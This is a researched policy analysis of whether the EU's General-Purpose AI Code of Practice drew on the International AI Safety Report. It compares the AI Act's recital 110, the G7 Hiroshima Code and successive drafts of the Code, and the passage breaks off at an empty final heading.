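# International AI assessments and the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

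## The assessments, the AI Act and the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide variety of tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its longest chapter sets out which large-scale risks developers of the most advanced models must assess before they put a model on the European market. The International AI Safety Report (the Report) surveys research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it may cause and how well the available safeguards work, but it makes no rules. An international group of scientists writes it under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal.

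Work on the Report and the Code overlapped in late 2024, they cover much of the same ground, and some of the same people worked on both. The Code may have turned the Report's science into obligations, but these connections don't prove it. The answer matters in practice because a regulator who wants to add a risk to the Code's list, or a developer who wants one removed, argues differently depending on whether the list rests on a scientific review, the wording of EU law or bargaining among the people consulted.

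### How the Report is made

The Report began at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries present, the EU and the United Nations agreed there to support a scientific report on advanced AI. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul, with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, before a summit in Paris. It involved 96 experts and covered evidence up to 5 December 2024. The project issued a First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) in October 2025. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 and involved over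 100 experts.

A writing group of independent researchers drafts the text. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts of the sections, and a consolidated draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil society organisations and an Expert Advisory Panel. About 30 governments, the EU, the UN and, since the 2025 edition, the OECD nominate members of the panel. The EU's seat went to a Commission official, who by January 2025 was listed under the AI Office, the part of the Commission that organised the drafting of the Code. Bengio and colleagues state that the panel gave only technical feedback. The writers decide what to do with the comments, and the chair has final responsibility.

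The UK government supports the work with money and staff, through a secretariat that its AI Security Institute shares with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, but it agreed that the scientists should have complete independence. The Report is therefore an international document but not an agreement between states. Governments that nominate panel members do not approve its contents, and each edition carries a disclaimer to that effect.

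The report also does not recommend policies. Its contributors disagree on several major questions, and Bengio presents the 2025 edition as a snapshot of scientific understanding "and consensus, or lack thereof". Drafters of a rulebook could find descriptions of risks and the evidence for them in the report, but no guidance on which risks a developer ought to test for and which it may ignore, so others had to make that choice.

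### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, the law behind the Code, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. They come in two layers. Article 53 obliges all providers of such models (the Act's word for the companies that place them on the market) to document their models and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models "with systemic risk", a legal term explained below. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, lists four of these duties:

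- evaluate the model in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks
- assess and mitigate those risks
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack and theft

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this upper layer if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or individual calculations. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of that part of the Code by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, opens with a statement from the chapter's drafters, who say they wrote it for an expected 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to limit the duties to the frontier.

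The Act leaves open how a company should carry out these duties, including how long to test and how many risks to assess and mitigate. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate codes of practice that fill in the detail.

### The Code and how it came about

The Code has three chapters. Two, on transparency and copyright, cover the duties of all providers under Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter, the relevant one here, covers the duties under Article 55. A company following it writes a general framework for managing systemic risk, then takes each model through a cycle: identify the risks, analyse them, compare the result with acceptance criteria the company set beforehand, and, if the risk is too high, add safeguards and repeat. The company reports the outcome to the AI Office before release. Every signatory with a covered model must assess four risks: loss of control,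 cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It must also look for other systemic risks.

Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show compliance by adhering to the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes. The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Act reserves the "presumption of conformity" for formal European standards, so CSET overstates the benefit of signing when it uses that term. The Code's own objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, include the caveat that adherence is not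 conclusive evidence of compliance.

The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and these experts drafted the text. Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, and the other three together produced the Safety and Security chapter. The process opened with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. Nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, other industry, civil society and universities attended, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Participants discussed each draft in working groups, and the Commission allowed them to comment at the meetings or in writing within two weeks.

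Model providers also met the chairs in separate workshops, which the European Commission held under Chatham House rules, so that nobody may attribute what a speaker said. The AI Office promised the other participants high-level minutes. The European Commission acknowledged that the first draft was already based partly on such a workshop. Several large developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, had also reviewed the 2025 Report before publication. Such companies could therefore press the same view of the risks on both groups of writers, which might partly explain any resemblance between the two texts.

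### Order of events

The table sets the editions of the Report beside the versions of the Code.

| Date | The Report | The AI Act and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit commissions the Report | |
| May 2024 | Interim edition | |
| 1 August 2024 | | AI Act enters into force |
| 30 September 2024 | | Drafting of the Code begins |
| November 2024 | | First draft, discussed from 18 to 22 November |
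| 5 December 2024 | Evidence closes for the 2025 edition | |
| December 2024 | | Second draft, open for comment until 15 January 2025 |
| January 2025 | 2025 edition | |
| March 2025 | | Third draft, open for comment until 30 March |
| 10 July 2025 | | Final Code |
| 2 August 2025 | | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | |
| February 2026 | 2026 edition | |

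The drafters could read the interim edition from their first day. The 2025 edition came out between their second and third drafts, so its published text could have influenced only the later half of the drafting. The 2026 edition came out seven months too late to influence the Code, but it can still affect how companies and the AI Office apply it.

Publication dates do not settle which document could have influenced the other, however. Evidence gathering for the 2025 edition had finished at about the time the second draft appeared, and anyone working on both projects knew what to expect from both. A passage in the December draft that resembles the January Report does not prove influence, but the Report's later publication does not rule it out.

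### Two meanings of "systemic"

Both documents use the word "systemic", for nearly opposite things, and a reader who matches them by vocabulary will go wrong.

The Act defines "systemic risk" in Article 3(65). *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of the research literature, quotes the definition in full. It sets three conditions. First, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that equal or surpass those of the most advanced models, according to the Act's text as published by the Future of Life Institute. Second, the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Third, it must be able to spread at scale along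 the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

Some legal scholars consider the AI Act's definition of systemic risk overspecified. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) compares the Act with financial regulation, which defines systemic risk in precise technical terms, and with the EU's Digital Services Act, which lists categories of risk instead of defining the term. The paper warns that a definition pegged to the current frontier may be out of date before anyone enforces it, and proposes dropping the condition about market impact. The specific definition also left the Code's drafters less freedom than a scientific panel has, so some differences between the Code's list of risks and the Report's will have a legal cause.

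Every edition of the Report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Bengio describes the systemic category in the 2025 edition as "broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models". These risks arise from many people and firms using AI at once, whereas systemic risks under the Act are specific to what the most capable models can do. The 2025 and 2026 editions both warn that the Act uses the term differently, but neither warning gives the full legal test. The 2025 warning describes how the Act picks out models, by training compute and number of users, rather than how it defines a systemic risk.

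Labour-market disruption shows how much the two meanings differ. It is listed first in the Report's systemic category in all three editions. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2%, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, within four months of ChatGPT's release. They say the size of such effects depends on how widely firms adopt AI and how employers respond, as well as on what the systems can do. Such harm can be large and affect society as a whole, but it is hard to call it specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, since a cheap and fairly ordinary chatbot can displace a copywriter. The legal question is still open, because economists quoted in the 2026 edition expect much deeper losses if AI comes to outperform people at nearly all tasks, and a risk of that kind would depend on frontier capabilities. But the drafters did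 not make labour-market disruption one of the four compulsory risks.

The Report also separates some risks that the Code groups together. It lists biological weapons and cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, while the Code classifies all three as systemic risks.

### What "drew on" could mean

The claim that the Code drew on the Report can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

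In its weakest sense, a link between the assessments and the Code means that they cover the same subject matter. Comparing their lists of categories is enough to show an overlap. But this overlap could easily have arisen without the assessments influencing the Code, because the Act already gave examples of systemic risk in recital 110 before the Code's drafters started work, and companies contributed to both processes.

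A stronger reading is that the drafters read the Report as background and that it informed how they understood the risks. The drafts cite the Report, and they share some authors with it, who almost certainly knew what it said. But a citation may have been added to lend authority to a choice already made, and people who worked on both documents did not necessarily rely on the Report's reasoning. How the Code treats scientific disagreement is a better test. If it drew the same distinctions as the Report about a disputed risk, that would suggest more than a shared topic.

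The Report could also have served as a stated criterion, meaning a document or type of document that the drafters said they would check a risk against. The evidence for this is in the legal texts and the drafts. The Act requires the Code to take account of "international approaches", a phrase it does not define, and the second draft included a test of whether major international frameworks and guidance sufficiently recognise a risk. Such wording is better evidence than resemblance because it records an intention, but it does not show which framework, if any, decided a given case.

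The most demanding sense is causal, meaning that some passage of the Code would have read differently if the Report had not existed. Dates can rule this out, as they do for the 2026 edition, but they cannot establish it. That would call for a change between two successive drafts, a matching passage in the Report, and some record of the drafters' reasons. The most likely place to find such a change is between the second draft of December 2024 and the third of March 2025, because the 2025 edition appeared between them. But the drafters were also working through comments on the second draft in those weeks, from a group of participants that the European Commission put at around 1,000, and only an outline of what companies told them in the workshops is on record, so any change in the third draft has several possible causes.

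If a company or an official has cited the Report when applying the Code since July 2025, that is evidence that the two work together in practice, but not that the drafters used the Report.

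## The risk list already in the AI Act

The AI Act already contained a list of risks from general-purpose models when the Code's drafters started work in October 2024. Anything the Code shares with that list could have come from the law rather than the Report. How far this weakens the case for the Report's influence depends on where the list came from, when negotiators settled it, and how much it left for the drafters to decide.

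### What the Act required of the Code

Under Article 56(1) of the AI Act, the AI Office must take into account "international approaches" when it facilitates codes of practice. The Act does not define the phrase. Read literally, the duty falls on the AI Office and not on the people who write a code, but the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs took it as an instruction to themselves. In their opening statement to the EU AI Office's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they describe themselves as "principally guided by the provisions in the AI Act" and specifically mention Article 56(1).

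Article 56(2) lists the subjects that codes should cover at a minimum, including the identification of "the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level" and, where appropriate, their sources. The Act also has recitals, which are introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose and guide its interpretation but impose no duties. *Recital 116*, in the European Commission's online text, states that codes of practice "should help to establish a risk taxonomy", or classification of risks. It also states that later reviews of a code should take international approaches into account. The Act thus left the classification to the Code but gave examples of the risks in Recital 110.

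### The risks in recital 110

The European Commission's online text of *Recital 110* has three long sentences. The first gives broad examples of systemic risk, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The second lists factors that affect the risk, including how autonomous a model is, what tools it can use, how the developer releases it and whether users can remove its guardrails. The third sentence is the important one here, because it attributes its list to "international approaches", the same phrase as in Article 56(1). It has eight entries:

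1. Misuse and loss of control. People may misuse a model deliberately, or the model may behave in ways that depart from what people intended.
2. CBRN weapons. Models may lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using them.
3. Offensive cyber capabilities. Models may help attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities in computer systems.
4. Interaction and tool use. A model with access to other systems may be able to control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure.
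5. Self-replication. Models may make copies of themselves or train other models.
6. Harmful bias and discrimination, with risks to individuals, communities or societies.
7. Disinformation and harm to privacy, with threats to democratic values and human rights.
8. Chain reactions, in which one event sets off damage that reaches a whole city, field of activity or community.

### When negotiators settled the wording

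The general-purpose AI rules took shape late in the negotiations. The Council of the European Union's note *Preparation for the trilogue* (28 November 2023) prepared member states for the last trilogue, the closed talks in which the Council, the European Parliament and the Commission agree on a law. Its draft rules already provide for codes of practice, but have no recital listing the risks. The phrase "international approaches" does appear, though in a duty on developers to help the Commission get codes written.

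The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) contains the list, with all eight entries in their final order and nearly their final wording. The document is undated. The file name of the circulating copy suggests 6 December 2023, the day the last trilogue opened, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

The Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) provides a firmer date. This note of 26 January 2024 contains the whole paragraph under its earlier number, 60m. It also records that the negotiators reached political agreement between 6 and 8 December and that technical staff spent part of January aligning the recitals with the articles. According to White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* (2024), the consolidated text leaked on 22 January, and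 all 27 member states endorsed it on 2 February.

Very little changed after December. By late January the negotiators had cut "or otherwise harmful content" from the first sentence. Between January and the final law, "devote attention" became "pay attention" and a model's "degree of autonomy" became its "level of autonomy". These two changes look like the work of the lawyer-linguists, who still had to revise the text. None of these edits added, removed or redefined any of the eight risks.

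The interim edition of the Report came out in May 2024, more than three months after the Council's note, so it cannot be the source of recital 110. An unpublished draft is also an unlikely source. Governments commissioned the Report at the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, less than three months before the Council's note and, if the file name is right, only about five weeks before the Commission's proposal. Nearly all of the wording also appears in documents that other people had published by the end of the summit, so a draft isn't needed to explain it.

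### Where the list came from

Most of the list comes from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies whose meetings the EU also attends. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven voluntary actions for AI developers. The European Commission published the code on its website some weeks before proposing the recital, on a page dated 30 October 2023 (*Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). The G7's digital ministers endorsed the wider package that includes the code on 1 December (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*), just before the final trilogue.

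The first of the eleven actions commits developers to test their systems and to "devote attention" to seven risks when they do. These risks correspond to the last seven entries of the recital, in the same order.

| Entry in recital 110 | Place in the Hiroshima list | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and loss of control | None | |
| CBRN weapons | 1 | The G7 text also mentions non-state actors |
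| Offensive cyber capabilities | 2 | The G7 text adds that such capabilities can be useful for defence |
| Interaction and tool use | 3 | The G7 text treats this as a risk to health or safety |
| Self-replication | 4 | Same wording |
| Bias and discrimination | 5 | The G7 text adds breaches of the law, including on privacy |
| Disinformation and privacy | 6 | Same elements in a different order |
| Chain reactions | 7 | Same wording |

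The recital and the G7 text share mistakes that two groups of officials would hardly have made independently, though both groups could easily have arrived at similar topics when worrying about AI in late 2023. Both texts omit the comma needed in "design acquisition", and both contain the odd expression "an entire domain activity". The recital's cyber entry has a mistake of its own that also points to copying. The G7 text refers to "the ways in which systems can enable vulnerability discovery". Someone reordered the phrase and dropped a word, so EU law now refers to "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled". The December proposal also still had the G7's verb, "devote attention".

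The G7 in turn seems to have built on an American text. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies published that July, lists five risks that the companies would give significant attention in testing: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyber capabilities; system interaction and tool use; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. The G7 list starts with the same five topics in the same order and repeats, nearly word for word, the remark about defensive uses of cyber capabilities. It adds nuclear weapons, models that train other models, threats to democratic values, and chain reactions. The recital also has these additions and, like the G7 list, lacks the comma found in the American text. The Commission therefore probably worked from the G7 version and not directly from the American one.

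The entry on misuse and loss of control has no equivalent in the Hiroshima list. It shares ten words with the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The EU was represented at the summit. Another phrase may also come from the Declaration, which describes frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities" of today's most advanced ones. The Council's note of 28 November uses the same words to define "high-impact capabilities", though the phrase is common enough that this could be a coincidence. The British government had also published papers on frontier AI for the summit, and similar ideas may have reached Brussels through them, but the Declaration is enough to explain the recital's wording.

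No record of the Commission's drafting directly confirms any of this. However, the December proposal contains a stray "such" in "international approaches such have so far identified", which may be left over from a "such as" phrase that named the documents. Laura Caroli's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the AI Act as "inspired by" the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. That is too broad for the whole Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, before the Hiroshima Code existed, but it fits this recital well.

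The "international approaches" behind the recital were thus a G7 agreement and a summit declaration, with earlier company commitments behind them. None of these is an international assessment, meaning a review of the evidence. The G7 text cites no studies for any of its seven risks, and the Declaration describes a shared scientific understanding of the risks as something its signatories still had to build. The officials who negotiated these texts may well have consulted researchers. But if a developer objects that a risk in recital 110 lacks scientific support, pointing to the Report cannot settle the objection, because lawmakers adopted the wording before the Report existed.

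### What the drafters would have listed anyway

Recitals are not binding in the way articles are, so the drafters could in principle have ignored recital 110. But a draft that left out CBRN weapons or cyberattacks would have been hard to defend. The drafters' job was to spell out what the Act means by assessing systemic risk, and companies and the AI Office would both compare the result with the Act's own examples.

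The Code would very probably have listed several of the same risks even without the Report. Three of its four compulsory risks (CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control) have direct counterparts in recital 110. The fourth, harmful manipulation, corresponds more loosely to the recital's entry on disinformation. In November 2024, Caroli wrote that the elements of the first draft's risk taxonomy were "already hinted at in recital 110".

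Shared headings in the Code and the Report are therefore weak evidence that one influenced the other. Both also have links to the Bletchley summit of November 2023, which commissioned the Report and issued the Declaration from which the recital took its entry on misuse and loss of control. When the Report and the Code both treat loss of control as a serious risk, they may each be following the concerns that governments endorsed at the summit.

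Recital 110 gives examples of risks but leaves most of the decisions needed for a rulebook to others. It does not rank the risks or require developers to assess each of them, and it expressly allows for others. The Code's drafters had to choose which four risks to make compulsory, and the recital does not explain why they did not include self-replication or discrimination as separate compulsory risks. Article 3(65) narrows the choice by requiring a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but people can reasonably disagree about which of the eight risks meet that condition.

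The list also can't be used as a taxonomy as it stands, because it mixes different kinds of things. Discrimination is a kind of harm, self-replication is a possible model capability, tool use is a feature of deployment, and a chain reaction is a way any kind of damage might spread. One incident could fall under all four. The harms still had to be separated from their causes, as recital 116 implies by mentioning the type, nature and sources of the risks.

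The descriptions also lack detail. On CBRN risk, the recital states that models may lower "barriers to entry", but it does not specify how much help counts, for whom, or compared with what a person could already find in a textbook or through a search engine. It is even less specific about loss of control, and does not indicate which capabilities or behaviour a company should test for. These are questions about evidence, and a scientific review could have made a real difference to the Code by addressing them.

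The Act's wording also allows for later documents. Recital 110 refers to what international approaches have "so far" identified, which implies that the list can grow, and recital 116 refers to those approaches again in connection with the review of codes. The Report, with its panel of government nominees, is a natural candidate for an "international approach", although the Act does not settle whether a scientific survey counts as one. The Code's drafters later made recognition in major international frameworks and guidance a test of their own, the coverage criterion in the second draft.

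The Report's influence is therefore easier to detect on points that recital 110 does not cover. A risk that the drafters added without support in the recital, or a distinction that appears in the Report and the Code but in none of the 2023 texts, would be much stronger evidence than another shared heading.

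## What the four versions of the Code cite

The second draft refers to the Report more clearly than any other version of the Code. In it, the drafters named the Report as one of four documents for checking whether a risk is widely recognised. In the final text, they justified the list of compulsory risks with only a general reference to "international approaches".

### The first draft

In the conclusion to the first draft, which the EU AI Office published in November 2024, the drafters named three international documents: the G7 Code of Conduct, the Bletchley Declaration and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of pledges that AI companies made around the Seoul summit in May 2024. None of the three is an international assessment. The drafters did not name the Report, although the interim edition had been out for six months. They also mentioned "outputs from relevant government and standard-setting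 bodies", which might include the Report, without giving titles.

The drafting plan also hints at what the drafters meant by international approaches. Its examples are the standards or metrics of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) and of standard-setting organisations. The second and third drafts give the same examples. These are tools for measuring risk, which a company would use after deciding which risks to look for.

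The first draft already listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, the automation of AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The drafters had not yet published any criteria for the list, and below it they asked participants which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic.

### The coverage criterion in the second draft

They answered their own question on 19 December. Section 3.1 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) sets out the considerations behind the list, in three groups:

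- **The legal definition.** The risk meets the first two conditions of Article 3(65), on high-impact capabilities and significant impact.
- **The nature of the risk.** The harm can happen fast, set off further harm, be hard or impossible to reverse, or result from the actions of a few people or a few events.
- **Practice.** Major international documents recognise the risk (coverage), developers can assess it, and somebody has already shown that at least parts of it can be assessed (established practice).

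Under the coverage criterion, a risk should be "sufficiently recognised in major international frameworks and guidance". The drafters gave four examples: the interim edition of the Report, the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, the interim report of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, and an OECD paper on the possible future risks and benefits of AI. The Report appears nowhere else in the draft's part on systemic risk.

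This is good evidence that the drafters treated the Report as an authority on which risks deserve attention. But the criterion gives the Report a fairly small role. The words "such as" before the four titles mean that other documents could count too, and the drafters did not specify how many documents must recognise a risk, or how prominently. They also gave a scientific review the same status as a G7 agreement, so a risk could meet the criterion through the G7 text alone, as most of the risks in recital 110 would have.

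The recognition criterion also does not distinguish between risks the Report covers because the evidence is good and risks it covers because experts disagree about them. A developer could accept everything in the interim Report and still dispute whether a chapter on a contested risk amounts to "sufficient" recognition of it.

The drafters state that they used the considerations to choose the risks in the draft, and they also wanted companies to use them to find further risks. The draft is inconsistent about whether companies must do so. Section 3.1 only encourages signatories to apply the considerations, while under Commitment 7 signatories commit to using them as a basis for adding risks. On the stricter reading, a company that signed this version would have had to consult documents like the Report when it drew up its own list of risks.

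#### Whether the criterion shaped the list

The second draft has five compulsory risks instead of six because the drafters merged the automation of AI research into loss of control, which they renamed "loss of human oversight". They kept cyber offence, CBRN weapons, manipulation and discrimination. The list therefore changed little after they published the coverage criterion.

The drafters may have had the criterion in mind from the start and written it down only when participants asked for reasons. Or they may have chosen the risks on other grounds and then described what those risks had in common. They put the matter to participants as an open question in November, which fits the second explanation slightly better, though people often ask for views on a question they have already thought about.

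The first draft listed features for describing a risk, and the drafters later turned two of them into considerations: how fast the risk develops and whether it sets off chain reactions. The list had no feature for international recognition, so the coverage criterion was new in December.

The changes to individual risks also point to the Act more than to the Report. In November the entry on manipulation included misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". In December the drafters cut all of these and, using the language of Article 3(65), added that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities such as autonomy and persuasion. They added a phrase to the CBRN entry about lowering "the barriers of entry" for malicious actors, which is close to the wording of recital 110. They also added large-scale attacks and critical infrastructure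 to the cyber entry, which makes it easier to show the significant impact that the legal definition requires. The drafters could have found support for these changes in the Report, but they did not need it to make them.

#### What else the second draft cites

Elsewhere the drafters cited outside documents to set a standard that companies must meet. Signatories would have had to protect unreleased models to the "SL3" level defined by RAND, an American research organisation, so that well-resourced criminals and disloyal employees could not steal them. The drafters referred to technical standards, such as those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for the details. They cited the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in a measure on whether governments have a say in a company's decision to release a model.

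The drafters did not use the Report in this way, even where it might have helped. For example, the draft would have required companies to run "state-of-the-art" tests, which it defines as tests that a majority of AI safety researchers would accept as among the best available. A regulator trying to establish what most researchers accept would naturally turn to a survey of the field, but the drafters did not refer to one.

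### Applying the considerations to two risks

The compulsory list includes cyber offence but not labour-market disruption. Comparing the two shows how much the coverage criterion could have affected which risks the drafters listed. The drafters did not publish scores for individual risks, so the assessments in this table are a reconstruction.

| Consideration | Cyber offence | Labour-market disruption |
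|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Mostly yes, since sophisticated attacks need strong models | Doubtful, since ordinary models can also replace some workers |
| Significant impact | Yes, through harm to public security | Plausible, through effects on society as a whole |
| High velocity | Yes, attacks can spread faster than defenders react | Mixed, with fast effects in some online work and slower ones elsewhere |
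| Compounding or cascading | Yes, if an attack disables power or communications | Possible, if lost wages reduce spending and cost more jobs |
| Irreversibility | Partly, since victims can restore systems but not recall stolen data | Partly, since some workers find new jobs and others do not |
| Asymmetric impact | Yes, a small group can do great damage | Mostly no, since the effect depends on many employers |
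| Coverage | Yes, in both the interim Report and the Hiroshima Code | Divided, in the interim Report but not among the Hiroshima Code's seven risks |
| Assessable by developers | Yes, by testing whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities | Weak, since a developer cannot observe most employers' decisions |
| Established practice | Yes, companies had promised such tests by 2023 | Partly, since economists have measured some effects |

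Cyber offence scores well on almost every criterion, so its place on the list is weak evidence that coverage mattered. The drafters could have removed the coverage criterion and still listed cyber offence.

Labour-market disruption is a more informative case. The interim Report lists it first among its own systemic risks, so it would have been a strong candidate for the compulsory list if prominence in the Report had been enough. But the drafters did not name it. The closest they came was "economic stability", one item in a long residual category that signatories would have had to consider when looking for additional risks.

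Labour-market disruption was probably kept off the list by the legal definition in Article 3(65), or else by the requirement that developers be able to assess the risk. A company can ask its model to attack a test network, but it can't run a comparable test on the labour market before release. In the second draft, however, the drafters accepted that a developer might be able to assess the harm from some risks but not reduce it. They also counted work by "the scientific community or other entities" as "established practice", so a study by economists would qualify. Labour-market disruption could therefore have been given a reasonable case under the drafters' practical considerations, which they were free to drop at any time. The case would have been harder to make under Article 3(65), which is law.

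The example shows that recognition in the Report was not enough to put a risk on the list. It might still have been necessary, since all five compulsory risks have some support in international documents. Testing that would require a risk that met every other consideration and failed only on coverage, and the draft does not mention one.

### The third draft and the Explainer

According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the drafters based the third draft of 11 March 2025 on a short list of 18 commitments, 16 of them for models with systemic risk, and moved the detailed measures into separate documents. They also dropped the performance indicators that had followed many of the measures in the December draft.

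The opening statement and drafting plan of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) refer to international approaches in general and do not name the Report or any other assessment. The coverage criterion may still have survived elsewhere in the draft. The commitment on risk identification is a single sentence that refers to the measures for the details, and a list of considerations like the one in the second draft would belong with those measures, in the separate Safety and Security section.

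*Safety and Security Framework*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is a sample risk policy for a fictional developer, based mainly on the third draft's Safety and Security section. It covers the same four risks as the final Code, so the drafters had probably settled on these four by March. The headings alone do not prove this, because METR also drew on AI companies' published policies. If the drafters had dropped discrimination from the list by then, the coverage criterion cannot have been the reason, because the Hiroshima Code names it as a risk.

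The drafters put some of their reasoning on a website rather than in the Code. The opening statement refers readers there for two lists of frequently asked questions and an "Explainer" on parts of the Code. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial site by a vice-chair of Working Group 2, presents the final text with the same kinds of supplement and attributes them to the chairs and vice-chairs. Zacherl asks readers to treat the Commission's documents as authoritative wherever his site differs from them. A source that the drafters cited only in the Explainer can therefore be evidence of their reasoning, but it is not part of what companies signed.

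In a letter, civil society groups say that the Explainer cited the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In these frameworks, the companies set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. If the letter is right, the drafters were by then supporting their choice of risks by pointing to what leading developers already did. That is closer to the "established practice" consideration of December than to coverage. It would not show that company policies had replaced the Report, since the Explainer could have cited both. The letter is a second-hand account, and the drafters may have revised the Explainer along with the Code.

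Small changes in the drafts' opening statements are weak evidence that industry practice gained influence. The first draft's opening statement lists the literature on AI governance, international approaches, other EU codes of practice and the expertise of the working groups as sources that informed the drafters. The second adds "industry best practice" and the experience of providers. The third keeps both additions but drops the reference to other EU codes. The evidence is weak because the first draft also mentions existing best practices and a workshop with providers, though only in its conclusion.

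### The final text

Appendix 1.4 of the final Safety and Security chapter contains the four specified systemic risks. The drafters explain the origin of these risks there only by stating that they took international approaches into account. They named no document, so they may have used the Report heavily or not at all.

The chapter does name outside sources for other purposes, among them a RAND report. The most relevant passage is Measure 2.1 of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which tells companies how to identify systemic risks. A company first compiles a list of risks that its model might pose. To do this it draws on three kinds of information:

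1. general information that does not depend on the model, which it may gather through literature reviews, incident databases or forecasts
2. information about the model itself and similar models, including past incidents
3. information from the AI Office, from the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts that advises it, or from other initiatives "endorsed for this purpose by the AI Office"

The drafters gave the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example of such an initiative. The company then analyses the nature and sources of each risk on its list and decides which are systemic. Finally, it adds the four specified risks, regardless of the earlier results.

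This procedure does not require a company to consider whether international frameworks recognise a risk. It retains versions of some other December considerations, such as the nature of a risk, but not the coverage criterion. The Report could still reach a company through a literature review or, if the AI Office endorsed it, as an outside initiative, but either way it could only help to add a risk. The four specified risks apply automatically, so a company could not use a sceptical passage in the Report to remove one from its list, though it could use the passage later when estimating how large the risk is.

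The rule for resolving doubts about the appendix on risks also does not mention the Report. Samwald and colleagues instruct readers to interpret the appendix in light of the AI Act's definitions of "risk" and "systemic risk". The first and second drafts contain the same instruction in slightly different words. Even in December, when the drafters cited the Report in the considerations, they did not ask readers to use it to interpret entries on the list.

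The table brings the references together. "Expert reports" are documents that describe or analyse risks, as opposed to agreements, standards and organisations.

| Version | Expert reports named in connection with the risk list | Other outside sources named | Use of these sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | None | G7 Code of Conduct, Bletchley Declaration, Frontier AI Safety Commitments | General background |
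| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Interim Report, UN advisory body's interim report, OECD paper | Hiroshima Code of Conduct, Frontier AI Safety Commitments, RAND security levels, network of AI safety institutes, technical standards | Choosing risks (the expert reports and the Hiroshima Code), setting requirements for companies (most of the rest) |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | None in the opening statement or drafting plan | AI safety institutes as a group; company safety frameworks in the Explainer, according to the civil society letter | General alignment with the Act; explaining the draft |
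| Final text, 10 July 2025 | None in the recitals, Measure 2.1 or the introduction to Appendix 1.4 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes, Scientific Panel, RAND report | Finding further risks (the Network and the Panel) |

### Possible reasons for the change

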